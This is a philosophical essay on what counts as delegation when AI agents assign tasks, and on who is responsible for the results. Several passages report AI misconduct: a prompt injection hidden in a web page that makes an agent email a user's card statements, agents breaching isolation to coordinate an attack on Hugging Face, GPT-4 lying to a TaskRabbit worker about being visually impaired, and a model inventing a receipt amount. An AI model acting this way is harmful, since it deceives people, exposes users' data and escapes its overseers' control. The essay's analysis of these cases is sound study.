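Whoever applies the definition has to choose the reference set that the alternatives come from. The agent intends to bring about a particular value of *O* if it intends to affect *O*, thinks that *a* could produce this value, and expects no other value that *a* could produce to be better.

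Suppose P can either assign the report to W or do nothing. Sending the assignment costs P 1 unit of utility, and a report is worth 10. P believes that W will produce the report with probability 0.9 if P assigns it, and otherwise not at all. Let R be whether W produces the report. Then:

- EU(assign) = 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- EU(nothing) = 0
- EU(nothing, R as under assign) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

Since 9 is at least 8, R meets condition 1. The only smaller set is the empty one. With nothing fixed, doing nothing is still worth 0, so condition 2 holds too. P therefore intends to affect whether W produces the report. Because a report is better than none, P intends that W produce it, as a mental-state account requires.

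Suppose assigning the report also adds an entry to W's usage log, and P does not care about that entry. If the entry were going to appear anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so the entry alone fails condition 1. The entry and R together meet condition 1, but R alone also meets it, so the pair fails condition 2. The entry is therefore a side effect that P foresees but does not intend.

The counterfactual definition helps with the mental health consultants. Troquard and colleagues' logic implied that the reluctant consultant, who signs the release form only to free a bed, intends the murders. Under the counterfactual definition he does not, because he would still have to sign to free the bed if the murders were going to happen anyway. The consultant who wants the family dead does intend the murders, because in that case he would have no reason to sign. The definition also resolves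 the problem of the silent manager, because it concerns the intention with which an agent does something, and she has done nothing to get the summary written.

Whether P intends an outcome can depend on which alternative we compare P's choice with. Suppose W and another worker, V, are both certain to produce the report, but W also archives the receipts, which P values at 2. Assigning to W is worth 11 and assigning to V is worth 9. If we compare choosing W with doing nothing, P intends both the report and the archiving. If we compare it with choosing V, P intends only the archiving, because V would have produced a report too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept such results. In their example, someone who picks one of two equally paid jobs intends to earn the money if the alternative is no job, but not if it is the other job.

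The choice of variables also matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades and the job they will bring, and who values the two equally. Their definition implies that she does not intend to get the job, because guaranteeing her good grades would also guarantee the job and so remove her reason to study. Adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment corrects this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention depends on the model, and that people may disagree about which model is right. An auditor who asks what P intended therefore has to defend the model of P's situation as well as the calculation based on it.

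Ward and colleagues find a further problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a program recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns an even higher reward, but the program cannot influence whether this happens. The definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, and does not intend the ordinary watching that it brings about. Ward and colleagues instead fix each outcome only in certain circumstances, and require both the set of circumstances and the set of variables to be as small as possible. On their definition, if an overnight job sometimes produces Mara's report regardless of what P does, P does not intentionally cause the report to exist by assigning it on those nights.

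### Testing for intention from outside

Nobody has written down the probabilities and utilities of a P that runs on a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a purely behavioural definition: roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would act differently once that outcome was guaranteed, subject to the same minimality requirements. To test P, an engineer could put a finished report in the folder where W's work normally arrives and see whether P still sends the assignment.

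Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for a system that always does what is best, however its environment changes, and that breaks ties in favour of the alternative. Fixing an outcome at the value it would have if P assigned does not change what assigning is worth. So if P switches to doing nothing once the outcome is fixed, doing nothing must then be at least as good as assigning, which is condition 1. Conversely, if condition 1 holds, such a system will switch.

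The behavioural definition applies very widely. A thermostat turns the heating off if someone lights a fire, so by this definition it intended to warm the room. A script that assigns every report to W does not intend to get reports, but it would if an engineer added a line telling it to skip the assignment when a report already exists. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth and consider the definition more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

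The researchers tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, this change showed that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another exchange, the researchers told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said "banana", but carried on if the user said "apple" instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to elicit "monkey", and so adopted a means as well as an end. The researchers gave single demonstrations, not measured rates, and had to judge whether an answer had changed in meaning.

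One result shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for or give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee, which was that the user would know how to make the explosive. Telling P that a report exists could have similar side effects, so it would be better to put a real file in the folder.

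### How much of the gap this closes

The intentional stance and the counterfactual definitions both ascribe mental states on the evidence of behaviour, which narrows the gap between the two main accounts of delegation. Critics of FIPA's message definitions objected that outsiders cannot check what a program believes or intends. But if P's intentions depend on what P would do in various circumstances, anyone who can run P in those circumstances can check them. Norman and Reed's behavioural account already needed facts about what W would do in other circumstances, to distinguish a W that follows a strategy from one that succeeds by accident.

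The argument from identical behaviour also becomes much weaker, because the two consultants would act differently if the murders were certain to happen anyway. The ward's records do not show this difference, but an engineer can often find out how a program like P would act in other circumstances by restoring it to an earlier state, changing one fact and running it again.

The accounts can still lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. When a bug makes P send W a pointless instruction, the counterfactual test confirms that P did not intend the result, since P would have sent the instruction whatever was in the folder. Norman and Reed's rules still make P responsible for it. The manager who gave the sham assignment had already bought the summary, so by the same test she did not assign the work to get a summary, but the employee still had to write one.

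### A delegator made from a table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that no amount of behaviour, actual or possible, is enough for intelligence. He grants his opponents a definition of a sensible reply, then imagines that programmers list all of the finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it has a sensible reply to anything.

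Someone could in principle build P as a table that lists its next step after every possible sequence of messages and files up to some length. This P would assign the report to W and chase W on Thursday. It would also pass the counterfactual test, because the table has an entry for the case where a finished report is already in the folder. But internally P only searches for the matching entry, and it is hard to believe that such a system has a view about what W can do.

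Block's argument concerns intelligence, and he thinks that older objections had already refuted behavioural definitions of belief and desire. One of these objections is that the effect of a desire on someone's behaviour depends on her other mental states. For example, a person who wants an ice cream will not reach for one if she thinks it is axle grease. GPT-4's refusal to translate illustrates the same difficulty, since we cannot infer its goals from the change in its behaviour without assuming something about its beliefs.

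The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a table. By Block's rough figures, a conversation of a hundred sentences would require 10 to the power 1,500 entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he attacks is about what intelligence is. This seems right, but the engineer can still rely on behavioural tests. If P passes a wide range of them, she can be sure it is not a giant table, so P's behaviour can be excellent evidence of an intention even if intending is not just behaving. A defender of the behavioural definition could add that the system must not use a table that grows explosively. As Block points out, this concedes the argument, because it is a condition on how the system works inside.

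Block's view rules out only some kinds of inner process, so it avoids the objection that it would deny a mind to anything built differently from us. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were quite unlike ours. Language models therefore don't fail his test merely because they are not brains.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else whispers to him. Whether this defeats Block's argument depends on what counts as behaviour. The suitor's behaviour matches a poet's if it is only the sounds he makes, but if it includes where the words come from, its description already contains the kind of fact that Block wanted to add. Block remarks elsewhere that the same movements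 can be throwing or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. Whether an act counts as "assigning a task" may also depend on its mental cause.

Block also insists that the machine's cleverness belongs to its programmers, who thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. We might similarly say that the programmers delegate to W in advance, through P, but they have never heard of Mara's trip and wrote the relevant entry only because they wrote all the others. So on a mental-state account that requires real inner states, probably nobody delegates this report to W. On a public-act account, P's message could still give W the task, which is a considerable advantage if we only want to know who has to write the report.

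### Belief and intention in language models

Philosophers disagree about what kind of system a language model is, though it is not a lookup table. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces these disputes to older disagreements about language and cognition.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words like "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. He argues that we normally apply "belief" to agents that interact with the world and can check their beliefs against it, and that a bare language model does neither. He thinks the word fits better when a model is part of a larger system that uses tools. P is such a system, since it opens card statements and checks whether a form comes back.

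Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. They reject the reply that a model can borrow its meanings by deferring to other speakers, though they allow that people can still learn truths from the model's outputs. If they are right, P's message to W is not literally a request, and P lacks at least the communicative intentions that Longin and Nguyen require. But the message could still count as assigning W the task under a public rule, just as a raised hand counts as a bid at an auction.

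On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They survey several theories of what makes an inner state represent something, such as carrying information about it or sharing its structure. They argue, from research into the models' internal workings, that language models meet key conditions of each theory. This supports the first of the three readings, on which beliefs are real inner states. Representation is not enough for intention, though, since a road map represents towns but has no goals.

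*AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which use a language model to make plans and carry them out, can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it examines, including the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's. On his view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. P assigns the report to W and not to Z, which would tend to get Mara a report if W can write reports and Z cannot. So P plausibly believes that W can write reports and Z cannot. But someone who thinks that belief requires experience will reject Stalnaker's theory, and P's conduct gives them no reason to change their mind.

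Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to postpone the dispute by calling the systems quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes it. A mental-state account could then define quasi-delegation, which P might well achieve. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could also be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, although it seems to differ in kind from a language model. ELIZA looked for keywords and answered a mention of a father, for example, with one of a few stock questions about fathers. Someone who predicted its next question from a desire to learn about the family would soon go wrong, because ELIZA would ask again about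 things it had already been told. The quasi-desire therefore supports far fewer predictions about ELIZA than about a modern model. Congdon is right, however, that we will eventually need to know whether P really has beliefs and desires, at least if anything important depends on whether P really delegates.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes attributing beliefs to a model as taking the intentional stance, and finds this often useful but harder than with people or animals. A model's beliefs depend far more on context, and a model readily takes a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If Mara's prompt describes W as a brilliant accountant, P may come to believe it or may only play a character who believes it. P would choose W in either case, so the choice alone is weak evidence of what P believes.

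### One belief behind sixteen answers

Researchers can measure how far a single belief explains a model's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on whether patients should have a test for kidney disease, which player in a game was secretly a werewolf, and how social science experiments would turn out. Each domain had 500 cases. For each case, the model answered sixteen separate prompts about the same unknown fact: one for a probability, two for a graded judgement, and thirteen for a decision, often with stated costs or betting odds.

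They then assumed that all sixteen of a model's answers to a case depended on a single number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. With complicated enough rules linking the number to the answers, one number could encode any behaviour, so they required the rules to be simple. For example, a higher degree of belief always had to make a "yes" more likely. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

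Earlier studies found that models' stated confidence did not match their actions, or that they decided differently when the same choice was worded differently. The weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested were also inconsistent. Acting when the chance exceeds one third should be equivalent to accepting a bet at two to one, but these models often bet only at a higher probability. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

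These results are good evidence that the intentional stance works for belief in capable models, at least for one-off questions with two possible answers. The study did not test whether it works for intention. The werewolf game is the closest to P's situation, since the model has to judge another agent, but it judges that agent's hidden role rather than its ability to do a job. A lookup table copied from a coherent believer would also pass these tests. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

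They also asked what has the belief. They had two models reason about each case several times from the same starting point, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs of P could therefore start with the same model and the same request but reach different beliefs about whether W can write the report, so one might choose W and the other V. If P delegates because of what it believes, the delegator seems to be the particular run, not the model.

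This fits Chalmers's view that the quasi-agent we talk to is tied to the memory of one conversation. It also means that P and W can be two agents even if they run on the same model. The case is harder if P's run ends once it has sent the assignment, and a new run of the same model collects the form on Friday. If the new run starts from P's notes, one can fairly argue that the same delegator has returned. If it starts with only a rule to pass on whatever W sends, the agent that wanted W to write the report no longer exists, although W still has to write it.

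## Artificial systems that assign subtasks: where the definitions disagree

Engineers already describe programs like P as delegating, whether or not P really has beliefs, and several papers define what they mean by this. Most of the definitions centre on a transfer from delegator to delegatee, usually of authority, so they belong mainly with the public-act accounts. But they also include elements of the other two families, and they differ on which systems can hand over or receive a task.

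### What the definitions require

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) gave an older definition of delegation as something people do when they want a task done and give responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They noted that the same relation would be assistance from the system's side, but they treated people as the delegators throughout because they did not want their arguments to depend on an AI system's having a "perspective". They defined an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not anyone would call it an agent.

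This combines a mental-state account of the delegator, who wants something done, with a transfer of responsibility. The drawback is that P cannot delegate anything to W, so there is no term for P's handover to W. Instead, Mara delegates to P, W and Z together, and Critch and Krueger accept that it may be useful to view such a group either as several systems or as one composite system. That was enough for their purpose of studying how people can understand, instruct and control AI systems.

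Tomašev and colleagues' definition of delegation covers handovers from AI systems to other AI systems and to people. Besides the transfer of authority and responsibility, the full definition requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some way of establishing trust. They define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegatee can do the task within the stated limits and as the delegator meant it.

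The full definition covers "intelligent delegation", which is delegation done well, so it would be too strict as a definition of delegation in general. If P sends W an ambiguous instruction and W accepts it, W still has a task, and the ambiguity is a reason to say that P delegated badly.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classifies an agent as delegated if somebody holds a mandate, or revocable authorisation, over it, and as autonomous if nobody does. By this test, a coding agent that works for a developer is delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, even if someone else chose its goal. The paper also separates the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts, from the delegator, who assigns it a task. In Mara's chain, P is W's delegator, but Mara is still the principal.

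That makes delegation a matter of public authorisation, but the paper's test for agency is closer to a behavioural one. An agent must have at least some perception, intent, sense of what matters, constraint and feedback, and we infer its agency from patterns in its behaviour over time.

*Babysitting AI Agents* also defines delegation by a transfer of authority, but it considers only people who delegate to AI agents. Its definition of failure depends on the user's mental state, because a delegation fails when the agent departs from the user's expectations about how it should carry out the task. An agent can therefore finish a task and still fail its delegator, for example by taking a drastic step without approval. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 4,367 that described such a failure, leaving out cases in which the agent simply lacked the ability to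 do the job.

But expectations can be private. Suppose Mara expected P to ask her before contacting the hotel but never said so. If P emails the hotel without asking, the delegation has failed by this definition, although P broke no instruction. On a public-act account, we would first ask whether she had conveyed the expectation, or whether any reasonable delegatee would have known of it.

None of these definitions is purely behavioural. Someone who saw only the messages and results would still have to find out who wanted the work done or who had the authority to assign it.

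### Six cases

To compare verdicts, we need one version of each account, with the earlier repairs:

- **Mental-state:** the delegator wants the delegatee to see to the task and has done something with the intention of bringing this about. The delegatee needs no mind.
- **Behavioural:** the delegator issues a specification, the delegatee attempts the task because of it and has some choice about the means, and the delegator will use the result if it arrives.
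- **Public-act:** a message or other public act gives the delegatee the task under rules that hold between the two, and the delegatee accepts unless it already has a duty to do what the delegator asks.

For programs, "intention" has the counterfactual sense, which depends on whether the agent would still have acted if the result had been certain anyway.

| Case | Mental-state account | Behavioural account | Public-act account |
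|---|---|---|---|
| A program calls a subroutine | No, if a delegatee needs options | No | No |
| Fixed code routes a request to a specialist model | Not by the code, perhaps by its engineer | Yes, if the model has some choice about the means | Only if a rule gives the model or its operator a task |
| A planning agent starts copies of itself | Yes, once the copies' beliefs and goals diverge | Yes | Yes, if the rules give each copy its own tasks |
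| An agent follows instructions planted in a web page | Yes, by the page's author | Yes, by the page's author | No |
| Agents take work from a shared board where nobody assigned it | Only if someone posted it to get it done | Yes, if someone described the work and uses the result | No |
| An AI system assigns work to a person | Yes, if the system has the intention | Yes | Yes, if the person accepts or the system has authority to assign work |

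### Subroutines, routers and copies

Suppose P calls a subroutine that converts yen to euros. Tomašev and colleagues set such cases aside as too simple. They describe a "complexity floor", below which negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking the work would take more effort than the task is worth. This floor helps decide when to use an elaborate procedure, but it is a poor test for delegation. A manager who asks an assistant to post a letter has delegated a very simple task, while a subroutine that forecasts the weather is not a delegatee even though its task is very complicated. A subroutine is not a delegatee because it has no choice about how to proceed. The rules of a programming language also don't make it owe anybody anything, since they only determine which code runs next.

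Troquard and colleagues' logic does not guarantee this verdict. Under it, an agent sees to any result that is certain given its choice, even one that was inevitable anyway. Once P has made the call, the conversion is inevitable, so the subroutine counts as seeing to it, as does every other agent in the model. The formula for active delegation can therefore be true of P and the subroutine, for example while P is still deciding whether to make the call. Requiring that the result was not already inevitable would exclude this case.

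Suppose that a line of code in W sends every scanned receipt to Z, a model that only reads receipts, and copies the amounts Z returns into the form. On the behavioural account, this is delegation if Z has some choice about the means. On the mental-state account, it is not delegation, because the line of code does not send the receipt in order to get the amounts. It would send the receipt even if the amounts were already in the form.

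But the engineer who wrote the line may have delegated the reading. Unlike the programmers of Block's lookup table, she wanted Z to read every incoming receipt, including Mara's.

On the public-act account, sending the receipt to Z does not by itself delegate the task, because some rule has to make the request an assignment. If another firm runs Z under a service contract, the contract provides that rule, but the firm is the one that has to provide the amounts, so the firm is the delegatee and Z is its tool.

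The 2026 papers also disagree about this case. Tomašev and colleagues let an AI agent delegate to a specialist model with no notable agency. Such a model would probably not qualify as an agent by the standard of *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, so it could not be a delegated agent either. Tomašev and colleagues also trace constrained forms of delegation back to "mixture of experts" models, in which a routing module inside one AI model chooses which sub-networks will process an input. If that is delegation, producing one long answer may involve thousands of delegations. Since no one receives a task in any of them, it seems better to treat "expert" here as a metaphor.

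In the next case, P splits up the report by starting three copies of itself, one each for flights, hotels and meals. Agents that manage other agents are already in use. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse. It gave most of this work to AI agents, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents.

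P's copies can be delegatees under all three accounts, provided that they count as agents distinct from P. On the behavioural account, they are distinct if they are separate runs that exchange messages. Distinctness is harder to establish on the mental-state account, because a copy that starts with a full record of P's work also starts with P's beliefs and plan. At first it may take itself to be P. Its goals differ from those of the P that started it only once it reads the instruction to deal with the hotels and leave the rest.

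Exact copies are also a problem for the formal definition, which assumes that agents choose independently. Two copies with identical inputs and no randomness will always choose alike. One can never take on the hotels while the other declines, so the logic cannot represent them as two agents. Giving them different instructions or adding a little randomness would solve the problem.

The public-act account faces a puzzle here because a commitment needs a debtor and a creditor, and someone who resolves to sort out the hotels herself does not owe this to anyone. But rules can give one individual two roles, as when the sole owner of a company owes the company money. A task system could likewise give each copy its own entry, budget and deadline, and treat the hotels copy as owing its part to P. Nobody would then need to decide whether the copies share a mind, and if one crashed, the record would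 show which part of the report was missing.

### A planted instruction

Suppose W looks up the yen exchange rate on a web page. The page contains a hidden instruction for AI agents to email card statements to a certain address. W has access to Mara's statements and sends them. Tomašev and colleagues discuss such attacks as the "confused deputy problem", in which outsiders trick an agent that holds valid credentials into misusing them.

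The page's author wanted an agent to send him card statements and wrote the text to get one to do it, so on the mental-state account he delegated the task to W. He had no particular agent in mind, but an employer who advertises a job has no particular applicant in mind either. The author also delegated the task on the behavioural account, because W acted on his specification, had some choice about the means, and produced something he will use. On the public-act account he delegated nothing, because he had no authority over W and W never agreed to work for him.

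The public-act verdict is better, but the author's lack of a right to the statements doesn't explain why. If a gang leader asks a burglar to rob a house and the burglar agrees, the gang leader has delegated the robbery despite having no right to the house's contents. Longin and Nguyen's definition excludes this case because it requires the delegator to have the power to permit the action, which looks like another fault in it.

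The burglar knows whom he is working for and agrees to it. W is more like an accountant who pays a false invoice after a phone call from someone imitating his boss. The accountant carries out the fraudster's plan, but he thinks he is working for his firm. We would say that the fraudster tricked him, not that she delegated the payment to him. Falcone and Castelfranchi's strict delegation also excludes this case, because it requires the delegatee to intend to do the task for the delegator. So only the weaker forms of the mental-state account, which set no condition on what the delegatee believes it is doing, get this case wrong.

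*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines a delegator as whoever assigns the agent a task, but it is unclear whether planting the text counts as assigning. The paper's idea of a mandate is more helpful here. The page's author holds no mandate over W, so W does not become his agent by obeying him. W is still acting under Mara's mandate but has exceeded it.

### Work that nobody assigned

Agents post messages on a shared board for any other agent to read. Suppose one agent posts a note that the hotel receipts still need sorting, and another agent, W, sorts them. On the mental-state account, the first agent delegated the sorting if it posted the note to get somebody to do the work, but not if it was only keeping track of its own progress. On the behavioural account, it delegated the sorting in both cases, because W works from the note and the first agent uses the sorted receipts.

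On the public-act account, nobody delegated the sorting, because the note gave W no task. W could take on a task by replying that it will sort the receipts, since the other agents would then leave the sorting to W. But W would owe the work to the group, which would not have asked for it.

A task market differs from such a board. Tomašev and colleagues describe the Contract Net Protocol, in which an agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the announcer chooses among the bids. The announcer assigns the task by choosing a winner, so it has delegated the task on all three accounts.

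An incident in July 2026 involved both assigned and unassigned work. OpenAI was running AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Agents on the board assigned work to one another. One acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, METR found 9 that had at some point received assignments originating with this coordinator. METR also estimates that the coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR calls these counts uncertain because they compare two different ways of classifying messages.

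Other agents seem to have joined in without an assignment. For example, after one agent posted a promising discovery, another read about it, stopped what it was doing and began to organise work on the new project. Where an agent acted only on what it had read, this was coordination with no known delegator. It can be hard to tell whether an agent had been given an assignment. In one case, METR could only infer from an agent's recorded reasoning that it had probably received an order.

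The assigned work is harder to classify on a public-act account. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and had given the coordinator no authority. But the recipients often took on the work, as the burglar did. The agents also developed conventions for pausing shared work, vetoing a step and recording who was in charge of what, and METR found that in many cases they seemed to follow these conventions sensibly. If these conventions were rules that held within the group, the coordinator delegated tasks there, even though none of the agents had those tasks under OpenAI's rules.

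That conclusion depends on why the recipients complied. METR notes that they may have taken other agents' requests and assignments to be instructions. If they understood that another agent wanted help and agreed to give it, they were like the burglar. If they would have obeyed any text that looked like an instruction, they were closer to W when it read the web page.

### Work for a person

AI systems already assign work to people. Tomašev and colleagues cite ride-hailing and logistics firms, whose software allocates jobs to workers, puts the jobs in order and sets performance targets. Neither Critch and Krueger nor *Babysitting AI Agents* covers this case, because both treat delegation as going from people to AI systems.

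*The Start Button Problem* describes an early example, a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. The testers suggested in a prompt that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, could solve it. GPT-4 wrote to a worker, who asked whether it was a robot. After the testers prompted it again to reason about its answer, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision, and the worker solved the puzzle.

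On the behavioural account, GPT-4 delegated the puzzle to the worker. On the mental-state account, the answer depends on whether GPT-4 had the required intention and how much of the plan was its own. The idea of using a worker came from the testers, so GPT-4 may have been more of a go-between. The lie to the worker matters less than the accountant's mistake. The accountant mistakenly thought he was working for a particular person, his boss, whereas the worker meant to solve the puzzle for this client, whoever it was, and did. Similarly, someone who decorates a house for a client who gave a false name has still done the job for that client.

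On the public-act account, the worker had the task because he accepted it. It is less clear whom he owed it to, but presumably it was whoever held the account, since GPT-4 is not a legal person. GPT-4 could still have delegated the task. A taxi dispatcher assigns jobs on the firm's authority, even though the drivers owe their work to the firm rather than to her. Similarly, if Mara's firm lets P give small jobs to the staff, a message from P can give her colleague the task of ringing the hotel about a smudged bill. Without that authority, P's message is only a request, and the colleague has the task only if he agrees to do it.

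### Whether starting a system counts as delegating to it

Except where the delegatee is a person, these verdicts assume that a program can receive a delegated task. *The Start Button Problem* disputes this, arguing that what people do to an AI system "resembles more an activation than a delegation". Its example is an imaginary car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing. The robots make a substitute from other parts instead of stopping, and build a car that differs from the design.

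According to the paper, the robots have not acted, even if the result is inventive. They only executed a program that allowed for adaptation from the beginning. They could not refuse to start, whereas a person can hear an alarm clock and stay in bed. Programming the robots to refuse at random would not help, because the refusal would come from the programmer's will. A system that cannot refuse cannot give the acceptance that delegation normally involves, so pressing the button only activates the factory. The paper is partly a reply to Chan and colleagues, who hold that an AI agent can act autonomously on a delegated task even though it did not choose the goal.

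The objection is convincing for the subroutine, but less so for P. P starts up in the morning without a task and is already running when Mara gives it one at noon. *The Start Button Problem* would count her request as another press of the button, because she is telling the system what to produce. But then "activation" includes giving a goal to a system that has to work out how to reach it, which is much of what people mean by delegating a task to a program.

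The objection therefore depends on the delegatee accepting the task. But not every delegatee has to accept, since the employee sent to the press meeting had the task whether or not they accepted it. A defender of the objection could answer that the employee is at least able to refuse, but language models also refuse some requests, as GPT-4 did when it would not translate the instructions for an explosive. If this does not count because developers trained the model to refuse, it is unclear why a bank clerk's refusal to hand over cash without identification should count, since the bank trained her to do that. The paper's answer would be that she could override her training by her own will. That may matter a great deal to whether she is to blame for her actions, but her manager can give her a task without first finding out whether she has such a will.

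An account that mentioned only activation would also leave out much of what happened in July. People at OpenAI started all of the agents and gave them their cybersecurity tasks, but they did not assign the work that the coordinator handed out. If we say that each agent was only executing what a person had started, we have no word for what passed between the coordinator and the agents that took on its assignments. Any new word would have to distinguish an assignment from a suggestion, and an agent that had taken on a task from one that had only read about it, as "delegation" already does.

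## Who is responsible for delegated action

Suppose one of Mara's hotel receipts is smudged. The hotel charged 180 euros, but Z makes up an amount, 480 euros, instead of reporting that it cannot read the receipt. W copies this amount into the form, P passes the form to Mara, and she submits it. Her firm pays her 480 euros and bills the same amount to a client, who pays 300 euros too much.

Somebody should have made sure that the amount was right, somebody may be at fault, and somebody has to repay the client. The accounts of delegation bear directly only on the first of these, which is task responsibility, and they give different answers:

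| | Mental-state account | Behavioural account | Public-act account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Delegated the report, but what she owes her firm is a separate matter | Delegated the report, but what she owes her firm is a separate matter | Owes her firm an accurate claim if the firm's rules require one |
| P | Has to deliver an accurate report only if Mara delegated strictly | Attempted what Mara specified, but no duty follows | Owes Mara an accurate report |
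| W | Has to deliver correct amounts only if P delegated strictly | Attempted what P specified, but no duty follows | Owes P a form with correct amounts |
| Z | Has to read the receipts only if it knowingly agreed to | Is a delegatee if it had some choice about the means, but no duty follows | Has to read the receipts only if a rule gives it that task |

The behavioural column uses the simple definition. Norman and Reed's fuller theory adds social commitments, so its verdicts are close to those in the last column. Without the commitments, W and P are responsible for a completed form if that was what P asked for. However, under the success axiom, nobody is responsible for a form with correct amounts, because no such form exists. Neither version makes W responsible for the invention, because an instruction creates responsibility only for what was requested, and W asked Z to read.

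### From delegating to being at fault

Mara is not to blame merely because she delegated the report and it was false. If P has a good record and 480 euros is a believable price for a hotel, she may have done nothing wrong. If she remembers paying 180 euros and submits the form anyway, she is to blame, but she would be just as much to blame if she had filled in the form herself.

People can also be to blame without having delegated anything. Suppose the engineer who built Z made it return a number for every receipt, even unreadable ones, because users had complained about blank fields. She may be more at fault than anyone else, even though she never gave Z a receipt to read.

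The inference from delegation to responsibility looks stronger when the task itself is wrong, since someone who delegates a burglary is normally to blame for it. On the mental-state account, she wanted the delegatee to commit the burglary and did something to bring it about. The behavioural account requires only that she issued a specification and someone else followed it. She could meet that condition by asking a courier to fetch a laptop from 14 Mill Street, mistakenly believing it was hers. Her mistake would excuse her, but the behavioural definition doesn't include her beliefs.

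The mental-state definition doesn't record it either. She wanted the courier to fetch that laptop and asked him so that he would, but she didn't know it belonged to someone else. So even a definition that includes the delegator's intentions isn't enough to judge blame. We also have to ask whether the delegator knew, or should have known, what made the task wrong, and whether she had an excuse, such as a threat.

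Responsibility is harder to assign when a request is vague. Suppose Mara tells an agent, P, "Get me as much money back as you can," and P invents a hotel bill. If she hoped for this and worded the request vaguely so that she could later deny asking for it, then on the mental-state account she delegated the fabrication, and she is plainly to blame.

But she may have suspected that P might pad the claim and not cared how it got the money. The counterfactual definition of intention then implies that she intended to get the money but did not intend P to invent anything, because she would have had no reason to send the request if the money had been coming anyway. She is still to blame, because she knowingly took an unjustified risk at someone else's expense, which lawyers call recklessness. If she assumed that P would claim only what she was owed, she is at fault only if she should have known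 better.

Mara's message and P's conduct are the same in all these cases, so the behavioural account cannot distinguish them. The public-act account cannot either, at least if a reasonable recipient would not take the message as permission to invent bills. The mental-state account distinguishes the case where Mara wanted the bills invented from the others, but it does not distinguish the case where she was reckless from the one where she was trusting.

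### Liability without fault, and guilt without delegation

Liability often requires neither knowledge nor intention. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If Mara's assistant had made up the 480 euros to hide that he had lost the receipt, the client could probably claim against the firm. The usual reasons for holding the firm liable, which are not reasons to blame it, are that it benefits from its employees' work, can spread the cost of their mistakes, and is well placed to prevent them.

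An employer is not usually liable for the carelessness of an independent builder it hires, even though it has delegated work to the builder as it has to its own staff. Vicarious liability therefore depends on the kind of relationship between the parties, not just on delegation.

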